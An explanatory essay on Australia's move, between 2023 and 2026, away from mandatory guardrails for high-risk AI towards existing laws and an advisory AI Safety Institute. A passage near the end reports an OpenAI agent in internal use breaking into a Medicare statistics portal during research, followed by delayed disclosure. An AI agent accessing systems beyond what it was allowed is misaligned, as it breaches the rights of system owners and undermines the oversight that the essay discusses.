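# Australia's retreat from mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, 2023–2025

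## The case for mandatory guardrails, 2023–2024

The Australian government spent two and a half years deciding whether artificial intelligence needed its own binding rules. It opened a public consultation in June 2023 and in September 2024 proposed ten legal obligations, which it called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. In December 2025 it released a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws instead, supported by a new AI Safety Institute without enforcement powers.

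Australia had no general AI statute when the consultation began, though the government had offered voluntary AI ethics principles since 2019. Companies that used AI already had to obey laws that apply regardless of the technology used, such as consumer, privacy and anti-discrimination law. These laws mostly provide remedies after someone has been harmed. The argument over guardrails was about adding duties to act before harm occurs.

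### The 2023 consultation

The government published its discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, on 1 June 2023. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2023) consulted on whether the country needed voluntary tools and principles, enforceable laws and standards, or both. In the media release that launched the paper, *Safe and responsible AI*, industry minister Ed Husic called the safe use of AI "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with".

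RIMPA, an association of information managers, listed the detailed questions for its members in *Supporting responsible AI*. They covered whether the government should ban some applications outright, whether it should make transparency compulsory, and how rules would apply to general-purpose AI, meaning a model that people can use or adapt for many purposes. They also covered whether duties should fall on developers, who build or train AI models and systems, or on deployers, who use them to provide a product or service.

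The discussion paper also outlined three risk tiers, similar to those in the European Union's proposed AI Act. The law firm Sidley summarised them in *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023). Spam filters and shopping recommendations were low-risk and would require little more than self-assessment, staff training and internal monitoring. Software that assesses a loan applicant's creditworthiness was medium-risk. Surgical robots and self-driving cars were high-risk, and the requirements for them would include external audits.

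The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received 510 submissions and published 448 of them, according to its *Published responses* page. Roughly a fifth came from individuals. The department also counted 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who wanted more regulation. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, objected that the draft tiers would not match controls to the particular risks of each application, and that the scheme ignored the public-safety risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available. *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues, 2023), written for a university research centre on automated decision-making, raised gaps in enforcement and the burden of proof, and discussed the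 case for reducing risks in advance.

### The interim response

In its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published on 17 January 2024, the Australian Government accepted the central complaint that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". It reported that almost all submissions called for government action and that respondents broadly regarded companies' voluntary commitments as insufficient. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or regulatory guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to call for new laws or a dedicated AI Act. Together, the submissions identified at least ten legal frameworks that might need updating or clarification.

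The government wanted to focus on settings where harm is hard or impossible to reverse, and to let low-risk uses, such as automating internal business processes, "flourish largely unimpeded". As immediate steps, it promised a voluntary safety standard, work on labelling AI-generated material, and a temporary group of expert advisers.

The government accepted fairly firmly that higher-risk AI needed stronger guardrails, but its interim response was more cautious about binding rules than the reception suggested. It undertook only to consider mandatory safeguards and, if it found them appropriate, how to implement them. It did not promise a bill. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney nonetheless read the response as recognising that existing laws were inadequate, in *HTI welcomes the Govt's interim response to AI consultation*. In *Action to help ensure AI is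 safe and responsible*, Husic said the government had heard "loud and clear" that Australians wanted stronger guardrails for higher-risk AI.

### Why the department wanted duties before harm

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources made the full argument on 5 September 2024 in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). It argued from features of the technology that the law had defects.

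The opacity of AI models can make unlawful decisions hard to prove. Developers often train advanced models on more data than people can examine, and people cannot always trace how a model reached its output. Anti-discrimination law already forbids an employer from using screening software to reject a job applicant because of her sex, but she may not know that software made the decision, or may have no way to prove why it rejected her. The regulator has much the same difficulty. A duty to test the software for bias and keep the results would create the evidence they lack before any dispute began.

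Another argument for mandatory guardrails was that a single flawed system can make decisions about many people, in several sectors at once, before anyone notices. The department did not want to wait for "lengthy, often costly, litigation" to change industry practice. It cited a count of almost 150,000 new deepfake pornographic videos on the 40 most used sites in the first three quarters of 2023. That was more than in all previous years combined, and a court order against one uploader does little to reduce such a volume.

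The department also thought existing law often regulated the wrong party. Parliament wrote many statutes on the assumption that humans take the actions and make the decisions, and many place duties on the business that uses an AI model. That business may be unable to access the training data or alter the model, while the developer can do both.

The approach had regulatory precedents. Australian law already requires makers of therapeutic goods to meet safety obligations before sale, and the department pointed to gene and nuclear technology as fields with their own rules. It also invoked the precautionary principle, under which regulators act against grave but uncertain dangers without waiting for proof. It argued that low public trust was slowing the adoption of AI, so rules that raised trust and gave businesses certainty would help the industry grow. Its launch material quoted Husic as saying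 that "people want to know there are protections in place" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

The evidence of harm was real, but not all of it bore on Australian law. The department cited a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it favoured men, and a 2019 American study in which a system falsely matched African American faces up to 100 times more often than Caucasian ones. It also cited a faked audio recording of a Slovak party leader released two days before an election. These cases show that AI can discriminate and deceive, but not what an Australian court or regulator would have failed to do about it. To show that, the department relied on submissions, its expert group and an international scientific report. Its own reviews of health, consumer and copyright law, for which the 2024–25 budget had provided $4.2 million, were still under way or yet to start. The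 government was therefore proposing to fill gaps in the law before it had finished reviewing them, so a later government could ask for the reviews to be completed first.

### What would count as high-risk

AI could fall under the guardrails because of its use, or because it was a general-purpose model.

For uses, the department proposed principles in place of a fixed list. An organisation would have to consider the risk of harm to:

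- a person's human rights;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position, reputation or similarly significant interests;
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and extensive those harms might be, including how likely they were, how many people they would affect and whether its precautions worked.

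The worked examples help show which systems would count as high-risk. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance records probably would not. A rostering system might or might not be, since it could shut out an employee with caring duties if it wasn't designed to account for those duties. Facial recognition need not be high-risk when it unlocks a person's own phone, but it could be if an agency used it to decide who receives an essential service.

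This partly addressed the Gradient Institute's complaint about controls that ignore context. The EU and Canada had instead listed high-risk fields such as employment, biometrics and law enforcement. A list gives companies more certainty, but it can cover harmless uses within a listed field and miss new high-risk uses outside it. The department asked respondents which approach they preferred and whether Australia should ban any uses. It proposed to treat defence and national security separately.

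The department proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose AI models because nobody can foresee all their uses. A context-based test is hard to apply when the developer does not know how a model will be used, and the department argued that by the time a particular danger becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it.

The department was inconsistent about which general-purpose models the guardrails would cover. It confined the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models in one passage, but elsewhere extended the guardrails to every model that fits the definition, which includes any model that can be adapted to a variety of purposes. Read literally, that covers many small models with no special capabilities. The department evidently saw the problem, since it asked whether to set a threshold of computing power instead, possibly 10^25 or 10^26, or to rely on a scientific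 panel. Canada's bill, then before its parliament, covered all general-purpose models. The EU put a minimum set of duties on all of them and added more for those that posed "systemic risk".

### The ten guardrails

The guardrails would have applied from a system's design through to monitoring after its release. The department divided most of them between developers and deployers according to who could control the risk.

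| Guardrail | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish responsibilities and a compliance strategy; document staff training | Publish who oversees the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Follow instructions and manage the risks of the particular use |
| 3. Data and security | Check the quality and origin of data; store it securely | Do the same for any data it adds |
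| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test performance; monitor and refine after release | Watch the working system for new risks |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it and intervene | Train the people who oversee it |
| 6. Informing people | Build in ways to label AI-generated content | Tell people when AI decides about them or talks to them; label content |
| 7. Ways to challenge outcomes | No separate duty | Set up an internal complaints process |
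| 8. Openness along the supply chain | Explain capabilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to developers |
| 9. Records | Document data, design, training and testing | Record deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance before deployment | Possibly repeat the assessment after retraining or major changes |

Some of these guardrails were stricter than their headings suggest. Developers of general-purpose models would have to run adversarial tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous capabilities. An organisation training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government. Data sources would also have to be disclosed, though other parts of the scheme offered some protection for trade secrets. For labelling, the department asked only for "best efforts" because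 watermarking techniques were still immature.

It can be hard to tell who controls a model. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers and sells access can monitor and change it. If the developer releases the model openly, a deployer can alter it, perhaps enough to become a developer too. The department asked for views on when a deployer's changes should make it a developer and on what duties should apply to open-source models. End users would have no guardrail duties, but they would still have to obey ordinary law.

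On the same day, the government released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which organisations could adopt at once. It also had ten guardrails, and the first nine closely followed the proposed mandatory ones. The tenth asked organisations to engage with the people their systems affect, whereas the tenth in the proposed mandatory scheme required a conformity assessment. In its *Introduction to the standard*, the department addressed all organisations in the AI supply chain and suggested better record keeping as preparation for formal assessment later. Organisations could therefore use the standard to prepare for the law without having to prove compliance. In October 2025, the department published a simplified successor with six practices, the *Guidance for AI Adoption*.

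### Three legal routes

The department named no preferred way of giving the guardrails legal force. It compared three.

Parliament could amend existing laws one by one. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, a company working in a single sector would face less duplication, and the government could learn as it went. But regulators might define AI in different ways or give the work low priority. Parliament could add duties that apply before release only to regimes that already allow for them, such as therapeutic goods law.

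Framework legislation would put the definitions and guardrails into one statute. They would bind nobody until parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them with existing penalties. Every regulator would use the same terms, though they might still lack authority over developers.

A standalone AI Act would impose the duties directly on developers as well as deployers, under an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Setting up this system would take time and money, and its rules might overlap with existing ones. To limit this, the department suggested that, as in Canada's bill, a sector's own law would prevail where it met or exceeded the AI Act's standard. Medical software that the medicines regulator already supervises could fall outside the Act altogether.

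The department's diagnosis still pointed towards the standalone Act. If the main defect in existing law is that it seldom applies to developers before release, the first two routes would fix it only in some areas. The department acknowledged that amending existing laws might require elements of the other routes to introduce pre-release duties comprehensively.

### Support and objections

The consultation ran for four weeks, to 4 October 2024, and drew over 300 submissions. Some in industry supported the plan. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2024), which had sat on the government's expert group, urged ministers to implement the guardrails before the next election. The Human Technology Institute also welcomed the proposals in UTS's *Australia must seize the momentum for AI reform* (2024).

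The main alternative was still to improve existing laws, as industry groups had preferred in 2023. Its supporters could fairly argue that banks and medical device makers already answered to specialist regulators, and that another set of rules risked making them prove the same thing twice. The carve-outs were the department's response to this concern, but their success would have depended on agreements that regulators had not yet negotiated.

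The definitions also drew concern, including from the Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank. The Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary*, a briefing from the technology industry's lobby group, told members that the government was seeking feedback on the definition of high-risk uses. In 2023 the council had asked for clarity and certainty about regulation. Broad principles do not easily provide either, because each company must judge for itself whether it falls within them. The department responded that principles adapt better to new technology, that guidance could illustrate them, and that Australia might copy the EU's exemptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks.

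The department acknowledged that record keeping could be a major burden for small businesses and floated less detailed documentation for them. It gave no figure for what the ten guardrails would cost. This was a serious omission because the department claimed the scheme would encourage adoption, and an owner deciding whether to use AI will weigh the cost of compliance as well as the public's trust.

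Submissions in 2023 had already raised a different concern, that companies would underestimate their own risks if the government let them assess themselves. The proposals paper left this largely unresolved. Its tenth guardrail allowed developers, outside assessors or government bodies to carry out conformity assessments, and the department noted that Australia might at first lack enough qualified assessors. If developers certified themselves, the reliability of the assessments would depend heavily on how often a regulator checked them.

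### The Senate committee

In November 2024, after its own inquiry, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, in line with the standalone Act in the proposals paper. It wanted high-risk AI to be defined by both principles and a non-exhaustive list of specific uses. It asked the government to include general-purpose models, such as large language models, explicitly in that list, and to make sure that the final definition covered AI that affects people's rights at work.

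## The case for relying on existing laws, 2025

Labor won the May 2025 election without having introduced a guardrails bill, and Tim Ayres then replaced Ed Husic as industry minister. According to the newspaper report *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation*, Labor removed Husic on "factional grounds". His removal therefore does not show that the government had already turned against his policy.

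Husic's move to the backbench left the guardrails without their main sponsor. Ayres said the government would develop "an Australian approach", and Startup Daily reported that he and his department had begun work on lighter rules that would rely largely on existing laws in areas such as copyright and privacy. Husic kept calling for an AI Act, and in June he said he worried that Australia would continue without "something that is solid and uniform".

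The economic argument for the lighter approach came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent advisory body on economic policy. Treasurer Jim Chalmers had requested its inquiry in December 2024, while Husic was still minister, and asked for reforms that would measurably raise productivity. The commission released its interim report on 5 August 2025, just before Chalmers's Economic Reform Roundtable that month, as Capital Brief noted. *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint*, a law firm's commentary (Rountree, Lu and colleagues, 2025), called the commission's view of regulation "less interventionist".

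### The Productivity Commission's argument

In the interim version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the Productivity Commission took the view that AI creates few wholly new harms. People committed fraud, discriminated and faked images long before AI. AI makes some of these things easier and more common, so the commission wanted regulators to concentrate on the risk it adds in each use.

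It proposed doing this through "gap analyses". The regulator that knows a field would examine how people use AI there, how much that use adds to the risk of serious harm, who can reduce the risk and whether existing law covers it. Where the law fell short, the government would first try better guidance, stronger enforcement or an amendment. If those failed, it would write a new technology-neutral rule. It would write AI-specific rules only if neither course was workable.

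The commission cited the 2024 law on sexual deepfakes as a model of good reform. The law made it an offence to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or fake. Because it applies whatever tool an offender uses, it stays relevant as technology changes. But it places no duty on the company whose software makes the images, and the industry department had wanted the guardrails partly to impose duties on developers.

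The commission objected mainly that the guardrails would apply to every high-risk use, even where another law already controlled the risk, and that they might treat ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as high-risk by default. Its best example of duplication was medical devices. The medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its existing rules, so a manufacturer might have to prove the same thing twice. This assumes that both sets of rules would apply in full, but the department had suggested that medical software could fall outside an AI Act.

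The commission concluded that the government should pause the guardrails until it had completed the reviews and acted on them. It wanted the reviews done urgently but set no deadline.

Examining existing laws before writing new ones makes sense, because otherwise nobody can tell how much a new law would duplicate them. The main risk is delay. Regulators that each review their own statutes may also miss a problem that none of them is responsible for, such as the safety of a general-purpose model before its release.

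The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), delivered in final form on 10 December, summarised submissions in which critics raised related objections. ADM+S, the university research centre on automated decision-making, argued that opaque systems and supply chains make existing laws extremely hard to apply, and that these laws therefore need an overarching AI statute to work at all. The Human Technology Institute proposed a quick, high-level gap analysis alongside work on the guardrails. The Law Council of Australia supported the reviews but had reservations about a pause.

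The commission replied that guardrails designed alongside the reviews would still lack their findings. It accepted that AI can make liability harder to establish, but thought the remedy would differ from one law to another. It also objected that the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and record keeping, and so did not directly prevent harm. This objection is weaker, because testing can reveal a defect before it harms anyone. The commission acknowledged that Australia requires imported vehicle models to meet design rules before it allows them on its roads, because technology-neutral law would not deal adequately with design defects.

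### The $116 billion estimate

The commission estimated that AI would probably add at least $116 billion to Australia's GDP over a decade. It started from a calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect by the productivity gain in that activity. The commission thought two of his inputs were too low.

| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
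|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 20% |
| Exposed tasks where using AI would be profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in affected activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Productivity gain across the economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision at 2022 computing prices. The commission assumed that half of adoption would involve systems built for one firm, which would be profitable for 50% of exposed tasks as computing became cheaper. The other half would involve ready-made products shared by many firms, which would be profitable for 90% of exposed tasks, giving an average of 70%.

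Both calculations assume that AI saves 21.5% of the labour in an affected task. Acemoglu counted only that saving and multiplied it by labour's share of income. The commission assumed that half of all uses would also save capital. If eight programmers can do the work of ten, for example, their employer also needs fewer laptops and less office space. The commission counted the full 21.5% for those uses and 11.4% for the rest, giving an average of 16.4%.

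The resulting 2.3% is a gain in multifactor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together. Dividing it by labour's 53% share of income gives a 4.3% rise in labour productivity and GDP. Based on 2023–24 GDP of $2.67 trillion, that rise would add about $116 billion, or $4,300 per person, to a year's output once the gains had arrived. The estimate holds population, working hours and employment at current levels.

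The commission described this as a "back of the envelope" estimate and stressed that it was uncertain. The even splits between types of use are judgements. But most of the evidence on labour savings came from older AI models, and most of the studies the commission reviewed forecast larger gains, up to 13% in multifactor productivity. In its final report, the commission added that a gain of only 0.5% would still be worth about $26 billion.

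None of these inputs concerns regulation. The commission did not compare outcomes with and without the guardrails, so the $116 billion is an estimate of the possible benefit of AI and covers no part of the cost of the guardrails. Some news coverage blurred this distinction. *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan* linked putting the guardrails on hold with preventing the "stifling" of a potential $116 billion boost. In the same appendix, the commission estimated that complying with the Privacy Act costs larger businesses about $2 billion a year, but it gave no equivalent estimate for the guardrails.

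The commission's evidence that regulation would reduce the gains was indirect. After the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, investment in European technology ventures fell by 24% relative to the United States, and the entry of new apps into the global market halved. The commission acknowledged that most of this evidence was short-term. The regulation also covers personal data throughout the economy, a much wider field than high-risk AI.

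Australian businesses had mainly complained of uncertainty. The Australian Information Industry Association had urged ministers in 2024 to implement the guardrails before the election. It now described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment and supported using existing frameworks. The software company MYOB wanted to know whether the guardrails were still coming and who would carry the legal risk. Montu, a health company, feared overreach but said that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". Either passing or dropping the guardrails might have answered some of these questions. The commission expected a new law to add uncertainty because courts would have to interpret it and it might overlap with other laws.

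MEAA, the union for journalists and performers, questioned who would receive the gains. Its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) called the assumption that higher productivity automatically raises real wages "increasingly tenuous". ITS Australia, which represents the transport technology sector, liked the emphasis on outcomes but warned that pausing the guardrails carried risks.

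### From guardrails to guidance

In October 2025, the National AI Centre, a government body that promotes responsible business use of AI, published its *Guidance for AI Adoption*. It condensed the ten voluntary guardrails of 2024 into six "essential practices" and added templates that even very small organisations could edit. The government later offered a million free places in an online course based on the guidance.

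The Productivity Commission thought the guardrails were well suited to serve as voluntary guidance, especially for small businesses without formal risk procedures, and noted that many larger companies already did something similar. Such guidance can help a business that wants to manage its risks, but it gives regulators no new power over businesses that don't.

The government released its *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) on 2 December. Six of the plan's nine actions concern investment, adoption, skills and public services, and the last three concern safety. In the final chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the government made established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and left each agency and regulator responsible for harms in its own field. A new AI Safety Institute would advise them.

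The government also listed targeted reforms, at very different stages:

- It already had enforceable online safety codes and criminal offences covering non-consensual deepfakes.
- It had reviewed consumer law and planned minor clarifications, and had carried out or begun reviews of AI in health care and medical device software.
- It was updating the Privacy Act and consulting on copyright.
- It was considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images of people, and reforms to tackle algorithmic bias.

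The list contains no general duty on developers to test a model before releasing it. The government wrote that every organisation developing or using AI is responsible for identifying and responding to harms, but it proposed no new penalty for failing to do so. It said it "will not hesitate to intervene" if "bad actors or broader harms" required more regulation, but it did not say what evidence would lead it to intervene or when it would next decide. Regulators were to report any gaps in the law to the institute.

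This left more room for AI-specific laws than the Productivity Commission wanted. In its final report, the commission welcomed the plan but said that an explicit commitment to use AI-specific laws only as a last resort would give businesses more clarity.

### Abandoned or paused?

Neither the safety chapter nor the ministers' foreword mentions the guardrails. The launch release, *National AI Plan*, from Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, doesn't mention them either. Observers had to infer what had happened to them. *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan* reported that the government had "agreed to pause" them. MinterEllison, a law firm, told clients in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that Australia would not mandate them and would have no standalone AI Act. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*,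 the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal".

The Productivity Commission's final report, released eight days after the plan, supports the second reading. The commission kept its recommendations on gap analyses and on using AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, but dropped its separate call to pause the guardrails, which it now called the government's "previous proposal". It also widened the exception slightly, saying AI-specific rules could be justified where technology-neutral ones were feasible but could not adequately reduce the risk.

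The government abandoned the guardrails as policy but kept the option of legislating later. The commission had first recommended a pause, which would have kept the guardrails in reserve until the reviews were complete, but the government did not promise to return to them. *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* reported that the institute's advice would include whether Australia needed new laws in future.

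### Reactions

During Labor's internal dispute before the plan came out, Husic had objected that a "Whac-A-Mole regulatory approach", in which the government deals with harms one at a time as they appear, would lead to course corrections later. Labor senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah, who had researched medical uses of AI before entering parliament, was "trenchantly opposed" to his model. She argued that it would hold back a local AI industry and deprive the country of wealth.

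Business groups largely got what they had asked for. The Tech Council, the Business Council of Australia and Amazon were among those that had told the Productivity Commission that the reviews should come before mandatory rules. The conservative opposition, the Coalition, agreed on this point. In *Tim Ayres' Early Christmas Present for the Unions*, a joint release by Alex Hawke and colleagues, it said the plan "sensibly avoids" a dedicated AI Act, which it thought would slow productivity growth.

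The unions' position was more mixed. The Australian Council of Trade Unions had demanded a law barring AI from businesses that could not reach agreement with their workers, and had opposed delaying the guardrails. After the plan came out, its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, told Canberra Daily that the AI Safety Institute would play an important role in holding technology companies accountable.

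Academics were divided in the comments collected in Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025). Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed an approach based on gap analysis because it would help avoid the gaps and overlaps that new technology laws often create. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, thought it almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. This is a real difficulty for an AI Act, but less of one for duties that depend on how a system is used. Joseph Davis, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, thought the plan was weakest in its treatment of known and emerging risks.

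A commentary for the Lowy Institute, where Ayres launched the plan, called reliance on older laws a "structural gamble" and criticised Ayres for not explaining who would manage risks that involve privacy, competition, employment and national security at once. This criticism is harder to answer than a complaint about a single law, because the plan divides responsibility among regulators by field. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a civil liberties group, wanted a law modelled on the EU AI Act and dismissed the promised economic gains as "rubbery".

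### Stated reasons and attributed motives

The government argued that its approach was flexible, practical and based on risk, and that it used regulators' existing expertise. It wanted to give businesses certainty and investors stable conditions. According to Startup Daily, Ayres said the plan would build public trust while keeping barriers to innovation low.

The argument from expertise is well supported in medicine, where the regulator had compared its own rules with the guardrails in detail. In other fields, it depends on regulators' resources. DIGI, a digital industry group, told the Productivity Commission that regulators would need funding to work out how far existing laws already covered AI.

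Certainty is a less decisive reason, because the department used it in 2024 to argue for the guardrails. The evidence on investment is also ambiguous. Between 2023 and 2025, companies announced plans for Australian data centres that could grow to more than $100 billion, and in 2024 Australia ranked second in the world for data centre investment. Much of this happened while the government was considering the guardrails, so the prospect of regulation did not keep data centre investors away, though it may have discouraged other businesses from developing or adopting AI.

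Critics suspected other motives. Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) accused the government of folding to "Big Tech". Technology companies had lobbied openly against early mandatory rules, and the outcome suited them, but that does not prove they caused it. The government also refused them a valuable copyright exception that would have let developers mine text and data to train AI in Australia, although the Tech Council's chair had called the country's copyright law a barrier to training there.

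There is even less evidence of American trade pressure. In the comments published by Scimex, Timothy Koskie, a University of Sydney researcher, cited "strong political headwinds" from the US administration against AI regulation, but he did not say that the administration had asked Australia to drop the guardrails. The plan records an agreement to develop a technology deal with the United States. This gave the government a reason to avoid friction, but it does not show that the government acted for that reason.

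### The March 2026 reply

The government responded to the Senate committee in March 2026, sixteen months after the committee recommended dedicated legislation. The Australian Government (2026) replied by theme instead of accepting or rejecting each recommendation individually. It repeated that established laws would "remain the foundation" and stated that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator". It again did not mention the guardrails.

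It did, however, restate a commitment to legislate a "digital duty of care" for online services. Technology companies would have to make their products safer for Australian users and have systems to prevent a range of online harms. The government was therefore willing to impose preventive duties for online safety, but declined to impose them on high-risk AI in general.

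## What the AI Safety Institute was given to do

The government announced the AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, a week before releasing the National AI Plan. The new institute's role was to advise existing regulators.

### The commitment made at Seoul

Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, in which governments agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI. It signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. The Australian AI Safety Institute describes the Seoul text fairly loosely on its website, as a commitment among countries to advance the science of AI safety. Ministers described a firmer promise. Ayres (2025) said in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* that Australia had signed up at Seoul to deliver an institute of its own. Charlton told the same press conference that the government was now "delivering on that commitment".

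By then eighteen months had passed, and several other countries already had institutes. Hundreds of AI experts, public figures and other citizens had called for an Australian one in March 2025, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had said Australia "desperately" needed one. Alex Hawke, the Coalition's industry spokesman, told the magazine that the announcement did not make up for Labor's "dithering".

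*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a ministerial briefing from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sets out the government's reasons. The department later released it, with redactions, under freedom of information law. The briefing said the announcement would reaffirm Australia's international commitments and the institute would be "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI". The announcement date fell in Australia's AI Week, shortly before the international network of AI safety institutes met in San Diego on 4 and 5 December.

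Charlton also argued that any rules made that day would "unquestionably be out of date" within six or twelve months, while an institute could keep learning. This is a fair objection to rules that name a particular technique or set a threshold of computing power. It applies much less to most of the proposed guardrails, because a duty to test a model and keep the results does not depend on how the model works. The government could also have had both an institute and guardrails for high-risk AI, as the campaigners had asked in March.

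In *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, Lane asked Ayres about Husic's mandatory rules. Ayres replied that he was building on Husic's work and that the institute was an important part of the government's approach. He did not say whether the guardrails would go ahead.

### Budget, teams and functions

The mid-year budget update provided $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute is a branch of the industry department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, and its staff are public servants under the usual employment rules. In February 2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers that the branch would have four teams:

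- Emerging AI Risks tracks new developments, "upstream" risks that arise in the models themselves, and "downstream" harms to people who encounter AI in use.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems to find dangerous capabilities and ways in which they fail.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and regulators on reducing risks, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
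- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from across government, follows what regulators do about the risks they learn of, and monitors changes in the law.

If testers found that an AI shopping agent misled customers, for example, the institute would brief the consumer regulator and track its response. The department wanted this tracking so that agencies would not overlook a risk. It partly addresses the complaint that dividing regulation by field leaves some problems that no agency is responsible for, although the institute cannot make an agency accept responsibility.

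The institute also represents Australia in what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members test models together and compare methods.

Businesses and the public mostly hear from the institute through the National AI Centre, which turns the institute's findings into guidance. The department chose the centre because it already had the contacts. But the centre also exists to encourage businesses to use AI, so it may find it awkward to tell them that the institute thinks they should avoid a product.

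### "Compliance" in November, advice in February

Ayres and Charlton (2025) promised in the original announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Some readers understandably expected it to police companies. The law firm Gadens called it "a national watchdog" in *Australia launches AI Safety Institute and releases National AI Plan*. Unions welcomed its capability to "hold developers accountable" in a statement in techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*.

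A week later, in the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the institute's role more narrowly. The institute would support existing regulators with "independent advice", and those regulators would ensure that companies complied. In a February briefing, the department told ministers that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has "no statutory powers".

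The ministers may have intended from the start that the institute would only provide expertise to the regulators that enforce the law. The department's planning was well advanced by 24 November, and the parts of its papers it released contain no plan for enforcement powers. The announcement was still misleading, because readers could not tell from it that the institute had no power to compel companies to do anything.

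The institute's independence is limited. Its staff may reach their own technical conclusions, but they work for a department that is also responsible for attracting AI investment. ABC News (2026) described the institute as "not a standalone, independent regulator".

### When a company refuses access or a test finds a danger

The institute cannot order a developer to let it examine a model before release. If a developer refuses, the institute can test the public version later, as any customer could, download the model if the developer publishes it openly, or ask partner institutes abroad what they know. Testing the public version may be enough to show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but it is a poor substitute for early access when testers need to examine the model without its safety filters, or when a problem needs to be fixed before the public can use the model.

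If a test reveals a danger, the institute can tell the developer, warn the relevant agencies and advise ministers to change the law. It cannot delay the release, require a correction or impose a fine. A regulator might be able to, if the danger falls under a law it enforces. The medicines regulator, for instance, could act against a faulty diagnostic tool. It is harder to identify a regulator that could stop the release of a general-purpose model for being unusually good at breaking into computer networks.

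The institute may also not be told about an incident. On 19 June 2026, an AI agent in internal use at OpenAI broke into a Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. The institute learned of the breach nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

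OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The government was responsible for the last nine days. Services Australia found the email a day late, in an inbox for security tips from the public, and then took several days to confirm the flaw. Requiring companies to report incidents would have helped, but the institute also needed other agencies to tell it promptly. In November 2026, the government proposed compulsory incident reports and independent evaluation of frontier models under a new regulator, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

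### Support and reservations

Groups that disagreed about the guardrails supported the institute. The Business Council of Australia had called for such a body, and Microsoft welcomed the announcement, according to The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* (2025). Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions called it "an important first step" towards making AI models, including those from overseas, follow Australian laws. Businesses could support the institute without accepting new obligations, and unions hoped it would help enforce existing ones.

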